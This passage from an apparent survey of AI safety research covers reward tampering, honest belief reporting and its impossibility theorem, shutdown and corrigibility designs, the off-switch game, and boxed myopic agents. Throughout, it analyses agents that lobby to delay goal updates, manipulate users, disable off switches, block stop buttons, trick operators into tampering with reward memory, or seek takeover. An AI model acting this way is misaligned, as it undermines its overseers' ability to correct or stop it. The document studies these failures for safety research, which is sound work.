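Blindness matters more if something in the environment can rewrite the agent's code. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents then have to choose between using the box and watching for threats, while the reward-seeking agent can do both. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simple case, the reward-seeking agent's optimal behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. A shared sensor therefore discourages tampering only while the agent needs the information it would lose.

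### Paying for the whole history

One remedy is to let the reward depend on everything the agent has observed and done so far. Suppose there is a deterministic policy $\pi^\dagger$ that reliably performs the task. The designers could then use the reward

$$R_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A_k = \pi^\dagger(O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_k) \text{ for every } k < t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An optimal agent follows $\pi^\dagger$, because any departure from it permanently ends the reward. In the gridworld, this function would reward an agent for taking one step up, walking right to push the diamond into the goal area, and then stopping. An agent that went to tape on fake diamonds would have to make a different move, and no later observation could restore its reward. The argument assumes that the record of the agent's actions is accurate, even if the observations are not.

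This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but gives designers little help in finding one. They would already need to know $\pi^\dagger$ to write the function down, and as Everitt and colleagues point out, they could usually program that policy directly more easily. People use reinforcement learning because they can recognise a finished task more easily than they can specify the steps. A useful function would have to detect success across many histories, including those where the agent has interfered with the observations.

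The existence of $\pi^\dagger$ is itself an assumption, because in an unpredictable or unfamiliar environment no policy can reliably do the task unless the observations reveal something about its progress. A history-based reward also offers no protection if the agent can replace the reward function, so designers would need a separate remedy for that problem.

### Paying for what the agent believes

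In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world. He compares this with how he cares about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

In one of his examples, a true-or-false variable $s$ keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random new one. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value of $s$. It can normally observe $s$, but it can also overwrite its own reading. When it stops overwriting, its reading shows the old value again, so it learns that a variable in the world has kept that value. The agent's utility depends on this underlying variable.

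An agent that keeps watching predicts correctly on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so its average score is $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. An agent that keeps overwriting its reading can only guess and averages 0.5, so the best policy is to leave the reading alone.

Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and does not prove the result for a broad class of agents. He also notes an exception in deterministic worlds, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything and so has no reason to protect its sensors. The agent also gains nothing by falsifying their readings, because its utility does not depend on them.

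Everitt and colleagues turn the proposal into a general design. The agent's predictive model summarises past observations and actions in a belief state $B_t$, which it uses to forecast future observations. The reward is $R(B_t)$, so observations affect it only by changing what the agent believes. An agent that remembers taping diamonds to its lens can believe that the goal area is empty even though its camera shows four diamonds.

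A belief state is a list of numbers, and its meaning depends on the predictive model that produced it. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the diamond is in the goal area. One model might encode this as $(0.9, 0.1)$ and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$. If the reward is simply the first number, changing the model reverses what the agent gains by doing:

| What the agent believes | Old encoding | Reward | New encoding | Reward |
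|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure the diamond is in the goal area | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| 90% sure the diamond is outside it | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

After the change, the agent gets more reward by pushing the diamond out, even though neither the world nor the reward function has changed. Further training or tampering by the agent could cause such a change.

This is another form of time-inconsistency. A TI-considering agent may have a reason to preserve its predictive model, or to match any change to the model with a change to the reward function. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current model will always produce its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no incentive to influence later models if the reward function is fixed and the predictive model is private, in the sense used earlier for the reward function. The designers must also make the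 agent plan as if its later selves will learn nothing from how the model changes.

Removing that incentive is not enough, because the reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. The belief state must also contain the relevant facts. Training a model only to predict observations doesn't encourage it to track the real diamonds if no future observation could reveal them. In the gridworld, this training does encourage tracking, because the agent can clear its lens and see the diamonds again.

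*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the approach needs an accurate model of the environment, but argues that inaccurate models cause simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair answer to worries about whether the agent understands the world, but it doesn't help designers identify which part of the agent's model represents diamonds.

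### Can training make an agent report its beliefs?

One way to find the diamonds would be to ask the agent where they are and base the reward on its answer. This would require the agent to answer honestly even when nobody could check. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. "Latent" facts are ones that the people asking cannot observe.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2026) analyses the problem with causal influence diagrams. In its main example, sunshine $Y$ affects the measurements in a weather report. The agent observes the report and a question about the weather, and its decision $D$ is its answer. The developers see the same report but not the sunshine, so there is no arrow from $Y$ to the training reward. Instead, an evaluator $E$ makes a best guess about $Y$, and the agent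 gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

They distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if $D = Y$. It is honest if it is the most probable value of $Y$ in the agent's own model $\mathcal{M}^A$, given its observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$:

$$D \in \arg\max_y \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D).$$

A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful policies coincide if the agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. Under these conditions, rewarding true answers rewards honesty, but the evaluator must know which answers are true.

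If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that maximises its reward will reproduce those mistakes. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, because it gives the answers that the evaluator would consider true. Their impossibility theorem shows that perfect feedback does not remove the danger. Suppose that

- the evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the training conditions,
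- the evaluator does make mistakes in some other condition,
- the training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training.

Then training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. In training the two answers are always the same, so the same policies are optimal for both goals. An agent that always aims to give the evaluator's answer gets a perfect score, and the training method does not rule it out. The agent answers wrongly only in conditions where the evaluator is also wrong.

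This could happen in the gridworld. Suppose an evaluator uses the camera to check the agent's answers, and the lens is clear throughout training. An agent that reports where the diamonds are then gets the same rewards as one that reports where the camera shows diamonds. Their answers differ only after someone tapes a fake diamond to the lens, which is when the designers most need an honest answer.

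### Assumptions and consequences for belief-based rewards

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of them, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. These assumptions make the problem easier, so dropping them would not help the developers. For example, an advanced system might have no concept that corresponds to "diamond", and then it would be unclear what counts as an honest answer.

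Their results on when honesty and truthfulness coincide, and on predictable mistakes by evaluators, also require that the best decision dep
 on the state of the environment and that the agent's answer not influence the reward by affecting the environment. The second condition rules out an agent that can tamper with the camera, but the impossibility theorem does not require that condition.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the training method is indifferent, meaning that it might return any agent that scores perfectly in training. Such a method might return an agent that fails outside training, so it cannot guarantee honesty, and this is all that "impossibility" means here. The theorem does not say how likely such a failure is, and it does not apply to a method that favours honest agents for reasons other than their training scores.

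This still undermines one natural way of building a belief-based reward, which is to train an agent to report its beliefs and compute the reward from its reports. Correct feedback in training does not guarantee that the agent will report a taped lens honestly. An evaluation simulator would report four diamonds while its own model contained none. The reward would again depend on what the camera shows, so tampering would increase it.

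Everitt and colleagues claimed only that belief states are interpretable in principle when the predictive model is stable. The theorem does not contradict this, because a correct way of reading the beliefs can exist even if grading the agent's answers may fail to produce it. Designers could instead examine the agent's internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback during training. But a program trained to translate belief states into answers could have the same fault if none of its training examples included a fooled evaluator.

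## Redirectability, or accepting new goals and shutdown

An agent with accurate sensors and undistorted beliefs can still pursue a goal that its users no longer want. The users then need to give it a new goal or switch it off. To be redirectable, the agent must have a response incentive on the signal that carries their instruction, such as the state of a stop button, so that every optimal policy acts differently when someone presses the button. It must also have no instrumental control incentive on that signal, so that it gains nothing by preventing, delaying or causing the press.

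It is hard to meet both demands at once. Let $D_1$ be the agent's decision before the instruction, $H$ the instruction, $D_2$ the decision afterwards and $U$ the agent's utility. An agent that responds needs an information link from $H$ to $D_2$. If $D_1$ can affect $H$ at all, the diagram then contains the path

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to U,$$

which is the kind of path that admits an instrumental control incentive on $H$. Removing the link from $H$ to $D_2$ would remove the incentive, but the agent would then ignore the button. Removing the arrow from $D_1$ to $H$ would mean keeping the agent away from anyone who might press it. Indifference methods, which Stuart Armstrong introduced in 2010, instead change what the agent maximises, so that its influence on the instruction no longer affects its score.

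Nate Soares and colleagues described a broader property, corrigibility, in 2015. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) recounts that a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves people's ability to shut it down even when it modifies itself or builds other systems. Indifference alone achieves less, because an agent with no reason to control its shutdown button also has no reason to repair it.

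### Holtman's safety layer

The agent in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* has an input terminal through which authorised people can upload a new reward function. Koen Holtman calls the uploaded function the payload. A fixed "container" function scores each step with the current payload. Without further protection, the agent would gain by manipulating people into uploading a payload that gives more reward. Holtman considers penalising manipulation, but he expects an agent with an enormous reward at stake to search for loopholes in any penalty, so he adds a balancing term instead.

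The state of the world has three parts, written $ipx$. Here $i$ is the current payload, $p$ is the payload one step earlier, and $x$ is everything else, including people's states of mind and the physical terminal. Let $V_f(ipx)$ be the discounted reward that an agent could expect from this state if it optimised the function $f$ for ever. The container function is

$$R_{\text{sl}} = i(x, x') + V_p(ipx) - V_i(ipx).$$

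The last two terms cancel while the payload stays the same. When the payload changes, the agent receives the old function's forward value minus the new one's. Suppose the agent could expect 10 points under the old function and only 4 under the new one. The balancing term is then 6, so the agent loses nothing by the change. If it could expect 1,000 points under the new function, the term would be −990, and the agent would gain nothing.

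Holtman proves two properties of this agent. The first, S1, is that it always chooses the action that would be best if the current payload were permanent:

$$\pi_{\text{sl}}(ipx) = \pi_i(ipx).$$

This requires a condition C1, that the terminal correctly records the previous payload, so that $p' = i$ at the next step.

A short calculation shows why S1 holds. Suppose that from the next step onwards the agent's total expected score is $V_i$, the forward value of its current payload. Its best action then maximises the expected value of $i(x,x') + \gamma V_i$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An agent that will optimise $i$ for ever would take the same action, which is worth $V_i(ipx)$. Adding the balancing term gives $V_i + V_p - V_i = V_p$, the forward value of the previous payload. The supposition therefore holds at this step too, and discounting ensures that no other set of values satisfies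 the same equation.

The second property, S2, is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. Take two worlds, 1 and 2, that differ only in how those signals arise. Then

$$\pi^1_{\text{sl}}(ipx) = \pi^2_{\text{sl}}(ipx).$$

S2 needs a further condition, C2, that changing the signal inside the agent's computer has no effect on the rest of the world except through the agent's actions:

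$$P(x' \mid i_1 p_1 x, a) = P(x' \mid i_2 p_2 x, a).$$

This is the privacy assumption from the analysis of reward tampering, and S1 describes how a TI-ignoring agent plans. S2 applies to the digital signal but not to the hardware that produces it, so the agent might still dismantle the terminal for spare parts.

### Three simulations of a car factory

Holtman tests the layer in a simulated factory that makes petrol and electric cars for 25 time steps. The initial payload gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. After the sixth step, people who have become worried about global warming upload a payload that gives −2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. At each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying, which delays the update by $L$ steps.

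An agent that lobbies for one step builds one fewer petrol car and loses 2 points. Each step of delay lets it earn 20 points from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. Ignoring discounting, lobbying should start to gain more points than it loses at about $L = 0.2$, and a baseline agent without the balancing term does start lobbying at that level. When its lobbying power is high enough, the update never happens. The agent with the safety layer does not lobby at any value of $L$, and builds petrol cars until the update and electric cars afterwards.

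In a second world, people who find that the agent ignores their update will attack the factory after three steps and disable its petrol-car machinery. The layered agent would never ignore an update, but it now lobbies when $L$ is between 0.4 and 0.8. It does so because the term $V_p$ bases its compensation on a hypothetical future in which it keeps building petrol cars after the update. The attack in that future reduces the compensation, so the agent does better by delaying the update.

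The lobbying disappears again when $L$ is 1 or more, and Holtman finds it encouraging that the layer becomes more robust as the agent grows more powerful. One toy world with one form of manipulation is weak evidence for that hope. The result is also a concern for anyone who builds agents of gradually increasing power, since those agents would pass through the middle levels, where the lobbying occurs, before reaching the higher ones.

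A third simulation lets the agent stop production for one step to install machinery that makes 16 petrol cars per step instead of 10. The baseline agent installs the machinery only if it can at least make up the lost production before the update. The layered agent decides as if the update were never coming, so when the opportunity arises at the sixth step, it installs the machinery just before the update and never uses it.

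Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness and compares it to a government agency that keeps granting solar-panel subsidies until the day the policy changes, even though everyone at the agency knows the subsidies have failed. He considers the blindness partly useful, because a project team that plans as if its goals were fixed spends no effort lobbying its managers. But it also leads the agent to over-specialise and to neglect maintenance that only a future goal would require. He proposes adding penalties for both problems to the payload, which requires people to foresee some of the flexibility they will need.

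### Making the indifference visible

The layered agent and the baseline agent have the same causal influence diagram, so the diagram cannot show which of them would try to influence the terminal. The balancing term cancels the benefit of doing so, but it is part of the reward function's formula, which the diagram's arrows don't show.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman deals with this by drawing two diagrams for each agent. The *learning world* shows the agent gathering observations in its real surroundings. The *planning world* is the model in which the agent works out its best action, which it then takes in reality. The designer can deliberately make the planning world inaccurate.

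He first describes an unsafe agent whose planning world is as accurate as its learning allows. Each terminal signal $I_0, I_1, I_2, \ldots$ determines the reward at its own time step. The initial payload counts new paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to install a function that always gives $10^{10000}$ points, and it chooses the terminal. Even if people would defend the terminal and the agent had only a 1% chance of overpowering them, the expected gain would justify fighting them.

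To make the agent safer, Holtman redraws the arrows in the planning world so that every reward depends on the present signal $I_0$. He also deletes the links from the signals to the agent's actions. No path from a decision to a reward then passes through a later signal, so the agent can ignore later signals when it plans. Installing the enormous reward function no longer raises its score, so the agent makes paperclips. At the next real time step, it reads the terminal again and builds a new planning world around whatever payload it finds.

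This agent behaves exactly like the 2020 agent with the balancing term. The property that the older diagram could not show now appears as a missing path, but only in the planning world. In the learning world, the agent's actions still affect the terminal, and the terminal still affects the agent's later actions. So a missing path shows indifference only in the diagram the agent plans with.

Holtman argues that even a sufficiently intelligent agent would have no reason to remove its stop button, because only the planner has the goal, and in the planner's world pressing the button does not stop the agent. The objection that the agent would see the button as an obstacle to its goal therefore confuses the two worlds. This reply works for an agent with this architecture, but it does not offer reassurance about a system that acquired its own way of planning through training.

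Even the intended architecture leaves indirect incentives. A planner with the goal of making paperclips might consider threatening people until they help. If its model of people is accurate, it may predict that threats work better when nobody can reach the stop button, and so block access to the button. Holtman suggests separate safeguards, such as a time limit and a mechanism that stops the agent when its plan's expected utility exceeds a set maximum. For the spare-parts problem, he suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and supplying scrap metal closer to it.

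### When obedience benefits the user

Holtman's properties concern the agent's attitude to a signal. They do not imply that the person sending it will give the right instruction, or that the outcome will be good. Carey and Everitt use causal influence diagrams to work out what else is necessary. Their *shutdown problem* has the path

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U,$$

where $H = 0$ is a request to shut down, $S = 0$ means that the agent and any helpers it created have shut down, and $U$ is now the human's utility. Keeping $D_2$ separate from $S$ allows for an agent that tries to obey but cannot, for example because it has already handed its work to other programs.

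Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can influence whether a user asks it to stop, and it can open a new window when the user does ask. They call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever someone tells it to, $P(S = 0 \mid do(H = 0)) = 1$.
- Vigilance: the human always requests shutdown if, on the information available to them, letting the agent continue would be worse than shutting it down.
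- Caution: shutting the agent down would do no harm on average, $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

Caution prevents an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. An agent could do this without disobeying or deceiving anyone, because a well-informed user would have good reason to leave it on.

Any policy that meets these conditions is *beneficial*, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[U] \geq 0$. If the human observes a situation where continuing would be worse than shutdown, the vigilant human requests shutdown, the agent obeys, and utility is what shutdown yields. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. So $\mathbb{E}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]$, and caution makes the right-hand side at least zero.

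An agent might also shut down at the right times without being instructable. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse given the human's information, whether or not the human asks. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, and a shutdown aligned policy that is also cautious is beneficial. A practical advantage of shutdown alignment is that nobody has to supervise the agent constantly.

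But shutdown alignment does not ensure that the human is in control. A chatbot could manipulate users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then do the opposite of what they ask. It is shutdown aligned because it shuts down exactly when it should. If users came to care only about having their instructions followed, the chatbot's expected utility would be −1, while shutting down would yield 0.

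Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that people want corrigible systems because such systems do not obstruct them if they change their minds. Carey and Everitt prove a version of this. A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it still does at least as well as shutdown under every change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. A single possible act of disobedience breaks the guarantee, even in a situation that never normally arises. They therefore define obedience with an intervention, $do(H = 0)$, which also covers requests that people never actually make. A policy that obeys only the requests that occur, but meets the other conditions, is *weakly* shutdown instructable.

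The definition of shutdown instructability permits some kinds of manipulation that Soares and colleagues wanted to exclude. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would not have to stop it as long as the overall result was better than shutdown. Shutdown instructability also describes behaviour and its consequences, whereas corrigibility is partly about what the agent attempts, so shutdown instructability is easier for observers to test. It is, however, always a property of an agent together with a particular human.

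### How the proposed algorithms fare

Carey and Everitt then ask which existing designs meet their definition. Let $R^N$ be the reward for the normal task and $R^S$ the reward for shutting down.

| Design | What the agent maximises | What it achieves under suitable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | At $D_1$, $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H = 1]$; at $D_2$, $R^N$ or $R^S$ according to the instruction | Weak shutdown instructability |
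| Causal indifference | $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid do(H = 1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid do(H = 0)]$ | Shutdown instructability |
| CIRL | $\mathbb{E}[U]$, while learning what the human values | Shutdown alignment |
| Constrained optimisation | Expected reward, subject to obedience, vigilance and caution | Shutdown instructability |

Utility indifference uses compensation, as in Holtman's balancing term. Before the shutdown instruction arrives, the agent acts as if shutdown could not happen. It therefore has no reason to prepare for shutdown, and may delegate its work to programs that will not stop. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, corrects this. The agent plans both for receiving the instruction and for not receiving it, while disregarding its own influence on which occurs, so it will avoid creating helpers that it could not shut down.

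Both methods fail when the agent has some other reason to manipulate the user. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulation directly increases the task reward and, as a side effect, sometimes keeps the user from requesting shutdown when they should. An indifferent agent manipulates the user, obeys whatever request results, and leaves the user with an expected utility of −1/4. It changes the request even though it has no instrumental control incentive on it. The proofs for both methods assume that an indifferent agent will leave the user vigilant.

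CIRL, the design in which a machine infers a person's goal from their behaviour, has a different weakness. Carey and Everitt describe two possible users who react differently to manipulation. The CIRL agent manipulates the user, then infers what they want from the distorted request, assuming the user is the more likely of the two. If the user is actually the other one, their expected utility is −2/3. An agent that followed the user's request without manipulating them would achieve 2/3 with either user.

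Constrained optimisation cannot fail in these ways, because it imposes the definition directly. But vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of the human's true utility function, and a designer who had that function could build an agent to maximise it, with much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and offer the definition mainly as a target. Designers might approximate caution by penalising large or irreversible effects, and support vigilance by having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan. Their theorem requires vigilance with probability 1, which neither measure would ensure.

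### The off-switch game

An agent can also have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action $a$ without consulting the person, which yields an unknown utility $U_a$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

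Let $\pi^H(U_a)$ be the probability that the person allows the action. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and its best alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U_a)\, U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a], 0\}.$$

A rational person allows the action exactly when $U_a \geq 0$. The robot then never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it considers both good and bad outcomes possible. The person's choice gives the robot useful information, much like an observation received before deciding.

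Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance to $U_a = 10$ and a 40% chance to $U_a = -10$. Acting at once is worth 2, and waiting for a rational person to decide is worth 6. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $q$, waiting is worth $6 - 10q$, so the robot still waits as long as $q$ is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth $9.5 - 10q$, so the robot acts without waiting if the person makes mistakes more than 5% of the time.

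The robot's deference thus depends on how uncertain it is about the person's preferences and how rational it thinks the person is. If it is certain of the preferences, deferring is optimal only when the person is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this acceptable in some cases. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

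Two other papers confirm and refine the trade-off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less incentive to allow shutdown when it knows a person is irrational and is too certain about what they want. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person sends a message about their preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate their utilities. The robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. Otherwise, it leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain, and even then it may disable it.

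The problem is harder if the robot can learn the same thing in another way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that it may then prefer to disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* reports a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues for a game in which neither player sees everything. Giving the person more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less willing to wait, because the decision to wait itself conveys information.

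So the robot defers because it has concluded that it should, and new evidence can change that conclusion. An indifferent agent does not depend on the user's competence in this way, but it also has no reason to value the user's judgement or keep the switch working.

### Putting deference before the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* avoids this dependence on the robot's estimate of the person by rewarding deference directly. It scores the agent on five separate quantities, in decreasing order of importance: deference, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact and success at the task. The agent maximises $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, with weights far enough apart that the lower-ranked quantities cannot outweigh deference. One of the conditions is

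$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible size of the task utility.

The agent scores +1 on deference if it waits for the human and −1 if it acts without permission or switches itself off, a difference worth $2\alpha_1$. It could gain at most $2\alpha_3$ in truthfulness, $\alpha_4$ in low impact and $2B\alpha_5$ in the task by not waiting. The inequality makes $2\alpha_1$ larger than the sum of these, so every optimal policy waits. This holds whatever the agent and the human know and however often the human makes mistakes, so the agent would also wait for the toddler's permission.

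Much of this theorem follows directly from rewarding the agent for waiting. The results for approximate implementations of the design are more informative. If the agent's learned scores and its planning are slightly wrong, the probability that it violates one of the safety conditions in a single round is at most a constant times the total error, and the constant is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. The paper also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible.

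Corrigibility does not guarantee a good outcome, since a corrigible agent can obey someone who allows harmful actions. The paper proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, and uses Carey and Everitt's result to show that its design is beneficial if the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless. It criticises earlier work with causal influence diagrams for assuming access to the human's utility function. The paper's own agent can defer without that access, but the guarantee of benefit still requires a vigilant human, one who recognises when continuing would be worse than shutting down.

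In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Vincent Conitzer does the opposite of making the system indifferent to shutdown: he makes shutdown its main goal. The system runs in a sandbox and can reach its shutdown button only by breaking out. If it is too weak to break out, it does the useful work its designers assigned as a secondary goal. If it is strong enough to escape, it presses the button and shuts itself down.

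Conitzer gives an informal theorem that developers using this scheme will never create a dangerously capable AI, under four assumptions. The developers must anticipate every dangerous capability when they build the sandbox. Capabilities must increase gradually enough for the developers to test a system that can escape but is not yet dangerous. That system must press the button at once. The developers must then stop building stronger systems. *The Law of Stop* (2026) objects that no engineer can guarantee the last assumption. The objection seems right, and it applies beyond this scheme, because no stop mechanism can prevent people from restarting a system or building another.

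### Disputed theorems about resistance

Whether agents need such designs depends on how likely they are to resist shutdown without them. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that two well-known theorems provide less evidence of resistance than people thought, at least in the cases that matter most, where someone asks the agent to stop because continuing would cause a catastrophe.

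Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. As Thorstad presents it, an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects when nobody presses the button, and will reliably press the button if it prefers the outcome it expects when the button is pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has manipulated the button.

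Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can similarly change an agent's preferences by providing evidence that continuing is dangerous. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to defying a request, which contradicts the assumption that it is indifferent to manipulating the button.

The point about evidence is essentially the argument of the off-switch game, so it also fails if the agent thinks the person is mistaken, or if the agent already knows what they could tell it. The point about caring assumes much of what designers are trying to achieve. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to dislike manipulating buttons. Thorstad answers that only agents that would otherwise cause a catastrophe even after an emphatic warning need this training, and that nobody has shown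 agents will be like that. They disagree more about what training produces by default than about the theorem.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved a theorem about whether a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in the training situations. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or continue to states it has never visited. If the agent cares enough about the future, swapping two of the rewards in any function that favours shutdown gives an equally likely function that favours continuing. When there are many ways to continue, only a small minority of the possible reward functions favour shutdown.

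Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if albino snakes never appeared in training. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it does not affect Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem about honesty, which is not a forecast.

Thorstad also argues that designs against resistance can reduce how much an agent achieves. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), building on Thornley's work, train agents in small grids to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The agents learn to choose at random between the available lengths and to collect as many coins as they can in the time they have. If a short run offers 1 coin and a longer run offers 100, an agent that chooses each with equal probability collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary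 agent would collect 100. The loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness does not count this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that run for the same time.

An agent that gives up coins to stay neutral about how long it runs is doing what its designers intended, though the loss is real when staying on would be harmless. The agent in Holtman's factory example takes a similar loss when it installs machinery for a goal that is about to change. In both cases the agent ignores a fact about its future that would help it do its task, because the same fact would give it a reason to interfere with the people in charge.

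## Ambition, or seeking power outside the task

An agent that leaves its stop button alone may still have a reason to acquire money, computers or influence, because these make almost any task easier. According to Omohundro's instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals are likely to seek power for this reason. A reward maximiser has a further reason, because if it took control of the world and removed everyone able to stop it, it could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, present what they believe is the first algorithm for general intelligence that eventually has no interest in doing this. They call such an agent unambitious.

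### A sealed room and a short horizon

Their agent is called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each time step it prints some text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The work comes in episodes of $m$ steps. In episode $i$, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}\right],$$

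where $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$ of that episode. Rewards in later episodes count for nothing.

Pressing a button opens the door, but first the computer ends the episode and enters a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator is back inside and the door has locked again. Cohen and colleagues sketch a building for this, with a glass box inside two concrete ones, near-vacuums between them, and sensors that erase the computer's memory and blow up the apparatus if air leaks in. They think a nation or a large company could easily afford it.

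Their causal diagram follows the conventions of causal influence diagrams and has separate nodes for the room and the outside world. During an episode, BoMAI's actions can affect its rewards only through the room. Once the episode is over, the operator can carry its influence outside and back again:

$$\text{actions in episode } i \to \text{room} \to \text{outside world} \to \text{room} \to \text{rewards in episode } i+1.$$

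BoMAI is not maximising the reward at the end of this path when it chooses its actions in episode $i$. An agent is unambitious in this sense if no path runs from its actions through the outside world to a reward it is maximising. Such an agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the outside world.

The design needs both the room and the short horizon. Without the room, BoMAI could act on the outside world during the episode to raise its reward. With a longer horizon, it could gain by persuading the operator to do something outside the room that raises its reward in a later episode.

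Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode has 10 steps and honest work gives a reward of 0.8 per step. After 4 steps, the agent could instead persuade the operator to leave and help it take over the world. It would then receive no reward for the rest of the episode and a reward of 1 at every step after that. An agent that counts reward over the first 1,000 steps expects a total of 800 from honest work and 993.2 from the takeover. BoMAI counts only the current episode's reward, so it expects 8 from honest work and 3.2 from the takeover.

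BoMAI has no incentive to seek or avoid effects on the outside world. So if the text that earns the most reward also leads the operator to do something harmful the next day, BoMAI will still print it.

### Why the diagram is not enough

The diagram describes the real room, but BoMAI plans with a learned model of the world. In practice, BoMAI is unambitious only if the outside world is also useless to it according to that model.

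More experience does not necessarily fix this. By the time the door opens, the operator has given all the rewards for the episode, but the computer stores them in memory, and someone could change that memory later. Cohen and colleagues imagine an advanced agent wondering whether it could trick the operator into starting some process outside that eventually alters a particular memory cell. Whether the trick seems worthwhile depends on what the agent takes its reward to be. Suppose that setting up the trick costs one point of honest reward:

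| What the world-model treats as the reward | Honest work | Trick the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The number the operator types | 8 | 7 |
| The number the memory holds in the end | 8 | 10 |

If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two numbers have always been the same. Both models then fit the agent's experience equally well, and both can make perfect predictions as long as the agent keeps behaving as it has. BoMAI plans with the single most probable model, so whether it is ambitious depends on which of the two models it considers more probable.

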